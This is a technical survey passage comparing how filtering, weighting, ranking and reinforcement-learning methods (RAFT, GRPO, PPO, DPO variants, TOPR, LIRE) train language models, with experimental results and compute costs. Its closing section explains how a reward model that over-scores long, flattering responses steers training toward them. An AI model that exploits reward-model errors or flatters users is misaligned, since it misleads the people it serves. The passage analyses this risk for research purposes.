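PPO stops lowering D's probability once D is 20% less likely, while TOPR continues with a decreasing weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this decrease puts a limit on the objective, and that the limit disappears if the ratio has any minimum above zero. The weight shrinks quickly for long responses. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 1% less likely, the response's weight falls to 13% of its original size.

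The taper applies only to bad responses. If it also applied to good ones, a good response that the model rarely gives would have almost no weight, and the model would be slow to learn it.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 16 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training question and 32 to each MATH question. Correct answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1. Each method made one pass through the data, with no KL penalty:

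- Without a taper, REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its GSM8K outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the automatic check required.
- PPO made little progress, because most responses soon left the range in which it learns.
- DPO did better than either, but clearly worse than TOPR.
- Training on only the correct solutions was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR.

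The most relevant comparison is with training on correct solutions alone, which suggests that the wrong solutions contributed something. Part of their contribution was probably better formatting. Of the four methods that used wrong solutions, only TOPR greatly reduced the number of unreadable answers, and a model can easily learn from negative examples not to leave out a phrase. In another experiment, the team trained the same model to judge whether solutions were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so formatting explains only part of the gain.

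Le Roux and colleagues also varied correct solutions' share of the total weight by changing the baseline. If half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.7 gives each correct one a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one −1.7, so the correct ones get 15% of the total. Accuracy was highest when this share was about 10% to 20%, and it fell markedly when the share was above 50%. This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who found that training on old samples works better when it relies more on the good ones. The taper may explain the difference. It weakens the negative examples as they go out of date, so their initial share of the weight overstates their influence.

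A related sampling rule keeps one correct solution per question and fills the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. It reached 79.6% on GSM8K over several rounds, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce and discarding any of them hurt performance.

The evidence for the exact form of the taper is weaker. Ordinary importance sampling, which multiplies every weight by π/π₀ without a limit, performed as well as TOPR under the default settings. It failed only with 60% negative examples and the limit on gradient size raised from 1 to 100. Unreadable or otherwise bad reasoning then rose from 12% of outputs before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

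### Ranking the whole list

Ranking losses use a poor response only in comparison with better ones. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, compare every pair of responses to a prompt. Write pᵢ for the average log-probability per token of response i. The ranking loss is

L_rank = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs where rᵢ < rⱼ

A pair adds to the loss only if the model finds the worse response more likely. For example, if responses A to D are ranked from best to worst and their likelihood scores p are −1.2, −1.0, −1.5 and −1.1, three of the six pairs are in the wrong order: B is ahead of A, and D is ahead of both A and C. Each of these pairs pushes the better response's p up and the worse one's down, so A is pushed up twice, C up once, B down once and D down twice. When all the pairs are in the right order, the loss is zero and the pushing stops, so no taper is needed.

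RRHF uses only the order of the rewards, so it treats a gap of 0.01 like a gap of 3.0. Its loss combines a ranking loss with an SFT loss on the highest-scoring response. As printed, the SFT loss sums over tokens while the ranking loss averages over them. For a 100-token response, the SFT gradient would then be about 100 times as large as the gradient from one misordered pair, so RRHF would be close to best-of-n fine-tuning.

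The experiments used HH-RLHF and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions. Each prompt had four responses from the model and two from the dataset. These are average rewards on test prompts:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | −1.18 |
| Best of four samples, no training | −0.97 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, responses from diverse beam search | −1.03 |
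| RRHF, responses from ordinary sampling | −0.96 |

Human judges compared the beam-search version of RRHF with PPO, preferring RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. RRHF therefore matched PPO while keeping only one model in memory during training. Its reward was also almost the same as that of the best of four samples, and Yuan and colleagues call it a "best-of-n learner". They report that the ranking loss is necessary, but a result this close to best-of-four suggests that the model learned mostly from the best responses.

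LIRE replaces the pairs with a single calculation over the list. It first computes each response's share of the list's total probability:

Pᵢ = π(yᵢ|x)^(1/T) / Σⱼ π(yⱼ|x)^(1/T)

The loss is −Σᵢ Pᵢ · Rᵢ, where T is a temperature and R is the reward after exponential normalisation, which gives 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03 for A to D. Its gradient gives each response a weight of

Pᵢ · (Rᵢ − R̄) / T

where R̄ is the average of R under the shares P. With equal shares and T = 1, the weights are +0.070 for A, +0.018 for B, −0.033 for C and −0.056 for D. Unlike RRHF, LIRE takes the size of the reward gaps into account. If D's share drops to 1% while the others stay equal, its weight shrinks to −0.003, so LIRE has a taper of its own. But it tapers good responses as well, which TOPR deliberately avoids. A good response with a tiny share of the list would have almost no weight.

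Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset. The table shows win rates against human-written responses according to two reward models, one of which also supplied the training rewards. SLiC-HF is another ranking method.

| Method | Dialogue (%) | Summarization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.9 | 39.0 |
| PPO | 63.6 | 48.1 |
| DPO | 72.8 | 59.8 |
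| SLiC-HF | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| RRHF | 65.3 | 46.7 |
| LIRE | 76.5 | 70.2 |

Human judges preferred LIRE's dialogue answers to DPO's 52% of the time, to PPO's 53% and to RRHF's 60%. LIRE's lead over DPO and PPO was much smaller with human judges than with reward models.

Every method in the table had only two responses per prompt, so the table does not show the value of a longer list. A separate experiment added two of Alpaca's own responses to each pair. After three passes through the data, the average reward was −0.774 with four responses and −0.813 with two. After a single pass, four responses did worse, at −0.977 against −0.883. Zhu, Liu and colleagues say that extra responses from one model bring diminishing returns. Longer lists also contain more good responses, so the small gain after three passes can't be attributed to the poor ones.

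Because LIRE's loss depends only on shares within the list, all the listed responses can become less likely, as with DPO. When the team trained on pairs, a Llama 2 model that had not gone through SFT sometimes produced repeated, meaningless words. They did not see this with longer lists or with Alpaca. Adding a small amount of SFT on the human-written answers, with a coefficient of 0.02, raised the win rate from 80.3% to 85.2%.

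### Putting the score in the prompt

Labeling a low-scoring response D with its score lets the model train on D without learning to give it to users. The trainer adds an instruction such as "generate responses of score −1.0" to the prompt, and the model learns to produce responses like D when the prompt specifies that score. After training, the prompt always specifies the highest score. This method is called reward-conditioned training, and its simplest form is SFT on every response, with each response's score included in its prompt.

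In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine the idea with DPO by turning each pair of responses into two training examples. For A and D, the prompt specifies a score of 2.0 in the first example, where A is preferred, and −1.0 in the second, where D is preferred. Training therefore lowers D's probability when the prompt specifies 2.0 and raises it when the prompt specifies −1.0.

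The main concern is good responses that are rejected because they were paired with better ones. If two answers score 9 and 8 out of ten, ordinary DPO trains the model to avoid the second, although it is nearly as good. On test data, DPO greatly reduced the probability of rejected responses that had scored 5 or more. Adding scores to the prompts made this drop smaller.

They trained several models on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

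| Training | Qwen2-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 20.9 | 49.2 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO with scores in the prompt | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| The same, using half the original pairs | 29.6 | 53.1 |

The last row has as many training examples as ordinary DPO, so the gain doesn't come only from doubling the dataset. The model also responded to the requested score. Qwen2's win rate was 31.2% when the prompt asked for 10, 28.7% for 8 and 25.6% for 6. The model trained with ordinary DPO reached only 24.4% when asked for a 10. The benefit on academic tests was small. Average scores changed by −0.3 to +0.9 points relative to ordinary DPO across five models.

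One ablation comes close to measuring what the poor responses add. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, ranked by a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 41.8%. Adding scores raised it to 44.7% without the examples that ask for the lower score, and to 48.2% with them. With a stronger reward model, the version without those examples reached 48.7%, and Zhang and colleagues consider that version sufficient. They argue that a weak reward model often rejects good responses, so keeping the rejected ones protects against its mistakes. If they are right, low-scoring responses help partly because some of them are good.

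The method needs scores that are comparable across prompts. GPT-4's ratings out of ten roughly are, but a reward model trained on comparisons might give 2.0 to an excellent answer to one question and to a poor answer to another. Converting each reward to its rank among responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested negative weights in isolation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight solutions to each. One run learned only from correct solutions and another only from wrong ones. Every wrong solution had a reward of −1. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts:

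| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

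On MATH, learning from wrong solutions alone recovered nearly all of PPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy. It also kept the model's ability to find a solution in many attempts, which training on correct solutions reduced. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.)

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which the team trained in the mode where it answers without first reasoning at length. Training on wrong solutions alone raised its single-attempt MATH accuracy to 94.0%, almost equal to the 94.5% it reaches when it reasons at length. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve its accuracy.

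The team avoided the unbounded loss described above by using PPO's clipped ratio and sampling new solutions as the model changed. Fresh sampling also helps when probability removed from one wrong answer moves to another. The second answer soon appears in the samples and training lowers its probability too, which does not happen with a fixed dataset.

The method still depends on the model already giving the right answer a reasonable probability. Suppose the next token should be 4, and the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.1. Penalizing 6 raises the logit of 4 four times as much as the logit of 9. If the probabilities of 4 and 9 were swapped, the logit of 9 would rise the most, even though 9 is also wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, and describe the method as refining what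 a model already knows.

Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong solutions alone. Including correct solutions at one-tenth weight prevented the decline. Correct solutions would then have about 15% of the total weight if 63% of the solutions were correct, as in the untrained model's MATH results. That share is within the range that worked best for TOPR, although the two experiments used different models and sampling schedules.

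### Verifiers and learned rewards

These results on negative examples come from mathematics, where a verifier decides which responses are wrong. A reward of −1 from a verifier means the response is wrong, whatever the model's other responses were. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the trainer has to subtract a baseline, and the sign of a response's weight depends on the other responses. In the group of four, B is 0.75 above average. If the model had produced only A and B, B would be 0.25 below average and training would push it down. Zhu, Xia and colleagues note this difference and leave open how their method would perform with continuous rewards or subjective tasks.

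The labels are also less reliable. A half-point gap between A and B means about 38% of labelers would prefer B, so lowering B's probability would often go against human preferences. Discarding B by mistake wastes a good response, but giving it a negative weight teaches the model to avoid it. Such mistakes matter more when the method relies mainly on negative examples, as the best settings for mathematics did.

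The mathematics of tapering doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so an untapered negative weight on old data is as unbounded with a reward model as with a verifier. The finding that wrong answers deserve most of the weight has much less support outside mathematical tasks. RRHF, LIRE and reward-augmented DPO all use learned or AI-generated scores, but they pair each poor response with a better one to the same prompt. A direct test would train a chat model only on responses that score far below the average for their prompt, sample new responses as the model changes, and have people judge the results.

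## Whether these methods match reinforcement learning in experiments

The usual case for filtering and weighting is that they work about as well as reinforcement learning and fail less often. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning on the best samples as free of "the instability associated with online reinforcement learning". Experiments can compare the methods in at least six ways:

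- Final performance is the accuracy or win rate at the end of training.
- Variation between runs is how much the result changes with a different random seed.
- Collapse is a sharp fall in performance, or in something like response length, during training.
- Loss of variety shows up as falling entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. It can also show up as fewer problems solved in many attempts.
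- Drift is the KL divergence from the reference model.
- Cost covers memory, responses generated and computation.

"Stability" can mean any of the middle four, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if a model ends up giving the same mediocre answer in every run, its results vary little between runs, but its answers are no longer diverse.

### RAFT against GRPO and PPO in mathematics

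Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with reinforcement learning in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the current model answered 1,024 problems four times each, and a verifier gave every response +1 or −1. RAFT trained only on the correct responses and kept all of them, because they tied for the highest reward. RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. REINFORCE used the rewards directly as weights, also with clipping.

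The figures are average accuracies over three benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO, repeated with new samples | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT performed about as well as PPO but trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama. RAFT++ reduced those gaps to 0.2 and 0.8. The table doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so gaps that small are best treated as ties.

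RAFT++ is close to a reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the verifier gave wrong answers 0 instead of −1, clipped REINFORCE would be identical to RAFT++. RAFT therefore matched GRPO only with most of PPO added, except the value model. Clipping was essential, since adding the probability ratio without it made RAFT worse.

### What GRPO does differently

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to its entropy, which had dropped much more quickly than GRPO's, because a model with little variety in its outputs rarely produces new lines of reasoning. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on Llama, entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ improved late in training. The higher limit mainly helps rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012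 before clipping stops the update from raising it further, while a token at 0.9 is unaffected because either limit would put its probability above 1.

Chance may explain part of the lost variety. When all four responses to a problem are correct, RAFT trains on all four and makes those particular wordings more likely. The direction is random, but the effects can accumulate, much as a small population loses genetic variants by luck. GRPO gives such a group no weight at all. The table shows the weight that each method gives to a right and a wrong response, depending on how many of the four are right:

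| Right responses | RAFT | REINFORCE | GRPO | Reinforce-Rej |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | wrong 0 | wrong −1 | wrong 0 | wrong 0 |
| 1 of 4 | right 1, wrong 0 | right 1, wrong −1 | right 1.73, wrong −0.58 | right 1, wrong −1 |
| 3 of 4 | right 1, wrong 0 | right 1, wrong −1 | right 0.58, wrong −1.73 | right 1, wrong −1 |
| 4 of 4 | right 1 | right 1 | right 0 | right 0 |

To find out which of these differences matters, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one step at a time on Llama. Dropping the problems with only wrong responses gave the largest gain in training reward. Training on such a problem lowers the probability of its four responses without a correct one to reinforce. Dropping the problems with only right responses did little by itself, but dropping both kinds kept entropy steadier. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej, the version that drops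 both kinds, matched GRPO's final accuracy with less drift from the starting model.

They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores problems for which every sampled response is wrong. One of their results does not fit this well. Subtracting each problem's average reward also gives these responses zero weight, so it should have brought the same benefit, but it raised the KL divergence and did not improve the reward. Subtracting the average also changes the weights for problems with both right and wrong responses, which might have hidden a gain, so the explanation remains plausible but this ablation doesn't settle it.

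It also can't explain why GRPO beats RAFT, because RAFT already discards wrong responses. The remaining possible explanations are that GRPO learns from wrong responses in groups that also contain right ones, and that its responses lose variety more slowly.

### A larger gap when responses are sampled once

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger advantage for GRPO when training Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on a kind of counting puzzle. One example is to take the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, multiply each by 3, take the remainder after dividing by 7, subtract 9 and find the most frequent value, which is −9.

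There were three sets of training prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of the mixed prompts that the untrained model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The last set contains the prompts most likely to give GRPO a mixture of right and wrong responses. Both methods used the same prompts and verifier:

- Rejection sampling fine-tuning drew 192 responses per prompt from the untrained model, kept every correct one after removing duplicates, and made four or eight passes through them.
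- GRPO drew eight responses to each of eight prompts from the current model, updated the model once, and repeated this 300 times.

Each method therefore had 19,200 responses to work with on the easy and mixed sets. On the 73-prompt set, GRPO had 19,200 and rejection sampling 14,016. Chaudhry tried nine settings per prompt set for rejection sampling, 27 runs in all, but used a single recipe for GRPO, taken largely from earlier work. The tuning thus favoured rejection sampling. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

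| Training prompts | Rejection sampling (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 74.3 ± 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 1.7 | 10.9 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so rejection sampling hardly changed accuracy and nearly all of the gap is GRPO's own improvement. (These scores come from the model's most likely answer. With random sampling, rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but GRPO with a reward only for stating an explicit answer reached 60%, so better formatting could account for that gain.)

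Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the rejection-sampling models solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model solved 58% after training on the mixed set. Hard prompts made up about a third of the mixed set, but only 595 of the 7,961 responses that rejection sampling kept (7%) came from them. A cap on responses per prompt, like the one Zephyrus-R1 uses, might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test one.

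Restricting rejection sampling to the sometimes-solved prompts lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Before training, Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage, reasoning that this advantage comes from choosing informative prompts. The restriction removed 20 hard prompts that the model had failed in all eight trial attempts. At least 15 of those had a correct response among the 192, so training lost some of its scarcest examples.

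Chaudhry then ran rejection sampling in three rounds, drawing new responses from the improved model each time. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The 3.2 is a rough figure because the three-round version also trained on more responses and took more steps, and moving the same model to a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

GRPO's lead is well supported for this task. Its responses were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a wrong answer. Even if every cut-off response from the rejection-sampling models had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. But on a test with longer and harder puzzles, 26% to 48% of GRPO's responses hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

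The study covers only one synthetic task, one model and LoRA training. Chaudhry added the three-round version and the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets after seeing the first test results.

### How often the model is sampled again

The two studies differ most in how often the model generated new training responses. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT generated them in every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's main version generated them once and reused them for several passes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how many updates passed before the model generated new responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with DPO, pairing a correct response with a wrong one. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies.

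| Method | New responses | Uses wrong responses | Points relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, Chaudhry | once | no | −10.9 |
| Rejection sampling, Chaudhry | three times | no | −7.7 |
| RAFT, Xiong and colleagues | every iteration | no | −4.0 and −2.5 |
| RAFT++, Xiong and colleagues | every iteration | no | −0.2 and −0.8 |
| DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | once | yes | −4.4 |
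| DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | every 100 updates | yes | +0.8 |
| DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | every update | yes | +0.6 |

The rows come from different models and tests, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. All three studies suggest that a single batch of responses from the starting model is not enough, or that repeated sampling helps. Lanchantin and colleagues' results also suggest that sampling at every update is unnecessary, since sampling every 100 updates worked as well. If the same held for Chaudhry's puzzles, GRPO's remaining lead after three rounds would be due less to sampling new responses 300 times and more to using wrong responses. Nobody has tested this on the puzzles, and GRPO's higher learning rate there may also have contributed.

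The number of prompts could also matter. Xiong and colleagues drew from 860,000 problems and would rarely have repeated one. Chaudhry trained on the same 100 prompts, or fewer, throughout, so the model had more opportunity to learn particular wordings from several passes over old responses.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the methods to perform alike. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) show in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO with a yes-or-no reward amounts to weighted fine-tuning on fresh samples, as REINFORCE does, if clipping and the KL penalty are ignored. In their experiments on school mathematics and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, this kind of fine-tuning performed comparably to GRPO.

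The version that Samineni and colleagues found comparable to GRPO trains on both right and wrong responses. Their result supports the view that GRPO is a form of weighted fine-tuning, but not the claim that a developer can discard the wrong responses or stop sampling.

### Why fresh samples help at all

It is not obvious why new samples should help when a learned reward model scores them. All of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from a fixed dataset, and the policy could have been trained on that dataset directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO on the original data and RLHF produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same preferences and training finds the true optimum of each loss.

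In practice, offline training did not match online training. The team trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using DPO for both versions so that the algorithm could not explain any difference. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries more often. When the team varied the amount of human data, the win rate of online training that started from the SFT model stayed roughly 10 to 12 points above that of offline DPO.

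"Online" has a weaker meaning here than it does for GRPO, because the policy generated only one batch of responses, as in Chaudhry's one-off rejection sampling. The experiment tests whether the model's own scored responses are better training data than a fixed set of comparisons, but it doesn't test whether frequent resampling beats sampling once.

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations. They rejected the first, that a model's own samples are intrinsically more useful, mainly by argument, because the samples contain no new human judgements. They examined the other five with experiments:

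| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Same penalty for both versions | The gap remained |
| More samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly three times as many prompts | Hardly any change |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Comparisons drawn from only one model | Online training still improved the DPO model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Accuracy on familiar and new responses | True, but they were already better on familiar ones |
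| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | Tasks where judging is not simpler | The gap almost vanished |

They favour the last explanation. A policy has to choose every word, while a reward model only has to recognise a good result, which may take a simpler rule and therefore less data to learn. Training against that rule then limits the search to policies that score well under it. As evidence, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

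Two experiments used tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. One used two-word summaries, and the other used a reward that measured word overlap with a human-written summary. Online training added about one point at most on the two-word summaries and nothing with the overlap reward. These results fit the explanation that online training helps when judging is simpler than writing, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and online training would also add little here if its usual benefit came from making up for poor coverage. With the overlap reward, the learned reward model may have scored summaries poorly because it wasn't given the human-written summary for a new post.

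The findings favour methods that score the policy's own responses, rather than DPO on a fixed dataset. RAFT, PLE and PPO all score the policy's own responses, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer PPO to a filter.

### Preference tasks

Nearly all the direct comparisons above rely on a verifier. For open-ended chat, the score comes from a learned reward model, so a fair test needs a judge that was not used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues ran such a test with 1,000 real user prompts, using a reward model to score responses during training and GPT-4o to judge the final models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

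| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, sampled once | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampled every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, sampled every 5 updates | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, sampled every update | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(A second table in the paper gives the untrained model 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with the same judge, so the size of the total gain is uncertain.)

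Sampling new responses at every update instead of once helped more on AlpacaEval 2, where it added about 22 points, than on the mathematics test, where it added 5. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, and each scored higher on one benchmark. The experiment did not include SFT on selected or weighted responses, so it doesn't show how RAFT or exponential weighting would compare.

Recent studies that would fill this gap are very scarce. Several have one part of the necessary design:

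- *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) includes PPO and best-of-n, but it applies best-of-n when the model answers a user and does not train on the selected responses.
- *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an outside judge. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 59.4% to 77.1%. The comparison is with another reinforcement-learning algorithm and has no filter.
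- *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but a reward model supplies the final scores. They were 0.211 ± 0.046 for PPO and 0.236 ± 0.023 for GRPO, too close to separate.

Older or narrower comparisons also leave open whether filtering matches a well-tuned PPO or GRPO run on preference tasks. VAR's test against GRPO used reward-model scores. PLE's test against PPO had independent judges, but only 50 prompts and a weak PPO run. Some of the most direct evidence on chat is still the original RAFT experiment of 2023, which used seven human judges and a PPO run limited to LoRA.

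### What "stable" refers to in each study

The studies attach different measurements to the same word, which makes their claims sound more consistent than they are.

| Study | Measure of stability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Entropy and KL divergence during training | RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO and drifted faster early on |
| Chaudhry | Spread over three seeds | 1.0 to 1.1 points for rejection sampling, 0.5 to 3.9 for GRPO |
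| Lanchantin and colleagues | Sudden divergence, and collapse of length or entropy | DPO often diverged, and entropy fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO |
| *Beyond Importance Sampling* | Drift from the reference model | PPO's drift levelled off while GRPO's kept growing |

Du and colleagues use yet another meaning for VAR, a loss that cannot fall without limit.

The results across random seeds give filtering only weak support. GRPO varied most on the easy prompts, where its three runs scored 70.0%, 75.3% and 77.7%, but all three beat every rejection-sampling run on the same prompts. The three rejection-sampling runs also shared one set of generated responses, so their spread doesn't include the variation that comes from generating new responses. On the mixed prompts, GRPO varied less than rejection sampling.

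Different measures of variety can also give different results. Xiong and colleagues found a clear difference in entropy, but Chaudhry found hardly any in the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On a set of only 100 problems, that share was 98% before training, 94% to 96% after rejection sampling and 96% to 97% after GRPO. By this measure, both methods made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

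Training with a simple loss instead of PPO can still be unstable and need careful tuning, as Lanchantin and colleagues found. In mathematics, response lengths could collapse when they kept DPO's reference model fixed, and accuracy fell too. With their chat settings, sampling every 100 updates was too unstable to use. They reduced sudden failures by raising a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero.

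### The cost of one budget

Suppose that a developer generates eight responses to each of 2,400 prompts, 19,200 in total, and that all the models are the same size. Count one unit of computation for generating a response or for running another model over it. A training pass costs three units, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as running the model forwards. With a learned reward model, a KL penalty for PPO and GRPO, and one pass through the training data, the totals are:

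| Method | Models in memory | Responses generated | Responses trained on | Units of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 192,000 |
| GRPO | 3 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 115,200 |
| RAFT, best of eight | 1 at a time | 19,200 | 2,400 | 45,600 |
| One-off weighted fine-tuning | 1 at a time | 19,200 | 19,200 | 96,000 |

PPO uses ten units of compute per response. Generating the response and running the reward, reference and value models take one unit each, and training the policy and the value model takes three each. GRPO has no value model, so it uses six. RAFT uses two units to generate and score each response, and three more to train on the one in eight that it keeps.

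The differences in elapsed time are usually smaller than the table suggests, because all four methods generate the same amount of text, and generating it one token at a time is slow. Weighted fine-tuning also loses its advantage if the developer makes several passes. Four passes would take 268,800 units, more than PPO. With a verifier and no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy in memory, as in Chaudhry's experiments.

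Chaudhry's measured times on one type of GPU, in hours averaged over nothing but summed across the three seeds, show how much depends on the details:

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling, training | Rejection sampling, with tuning and tests | GRPO, training | GRPO, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21.3 | 53.1 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Mixed | 7.0 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 32.0 |
| Sometimes solved | 5.9 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 29.4 |

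On two of the three sets, training with rejection sampling took about a quarter of GRPO's time. On the easy set it took longer, because the filter kept 13,834 responses and the best setting used eight passes. Searching for good settings then used up most of the time saved. The rejection-sampling times also exclude generating the shared responses, which GRPO's times include.

Generating new responses only every 10 or 100 updates can save time while still providing fresh samples, because separate machines can produce them as training continues. *ReST-RL* (2025) instead combines the approaches, using self-training to choose the points from which GRPO resumes. The combination took 1,752 GPU-hours, compared with 2,080 for plain GRPO, and reached a 9% improvement after 71 hours instead of 207.

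## Reward-model errors and the quality of the alignment

Filtering, weighting, ranking and reinforcement learning all train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Using less compute for training does not correct these mistakes, but the choice of weights affects how much harm they cause.

### One wrong score under four sets of weights

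Suppose response A scored 2.0 only because it is long and flatters the user, and its true quality is 0. The scores of B, C and D are accurate. The table gives the average quality of responses from a model that fits each set of weights perfectly, first if A's true quality were 2.0 and then with its true quality of 0.

| Weights | A's share | Average quality if A is worth 2.0 | Average quality if A is worth 0 |
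|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-four | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

Best-of-four makes the model imitate only A, so it gives the best result if the scores are right and the worst if A's score is wrong. Exponential weighting at β = 1 also favours A, but gives B enough weight to keep the average above that of equal weights. Nearly even weights reduce both the harm from the wrong score and the benefit of correct scores.

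Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes the mistake affect the weights of other responses. A's inflated score raises the group's average from 0.25 to 0.75, so C gets a weight of −0.25. Training then makes C less likely, although C is better than both A and the true average.

Softening the weights with a larger β protects less against consistent reward-model errors than against random ones. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bonus for length keeps pushing the model toward longer responses, and a larger β only weakens that push.

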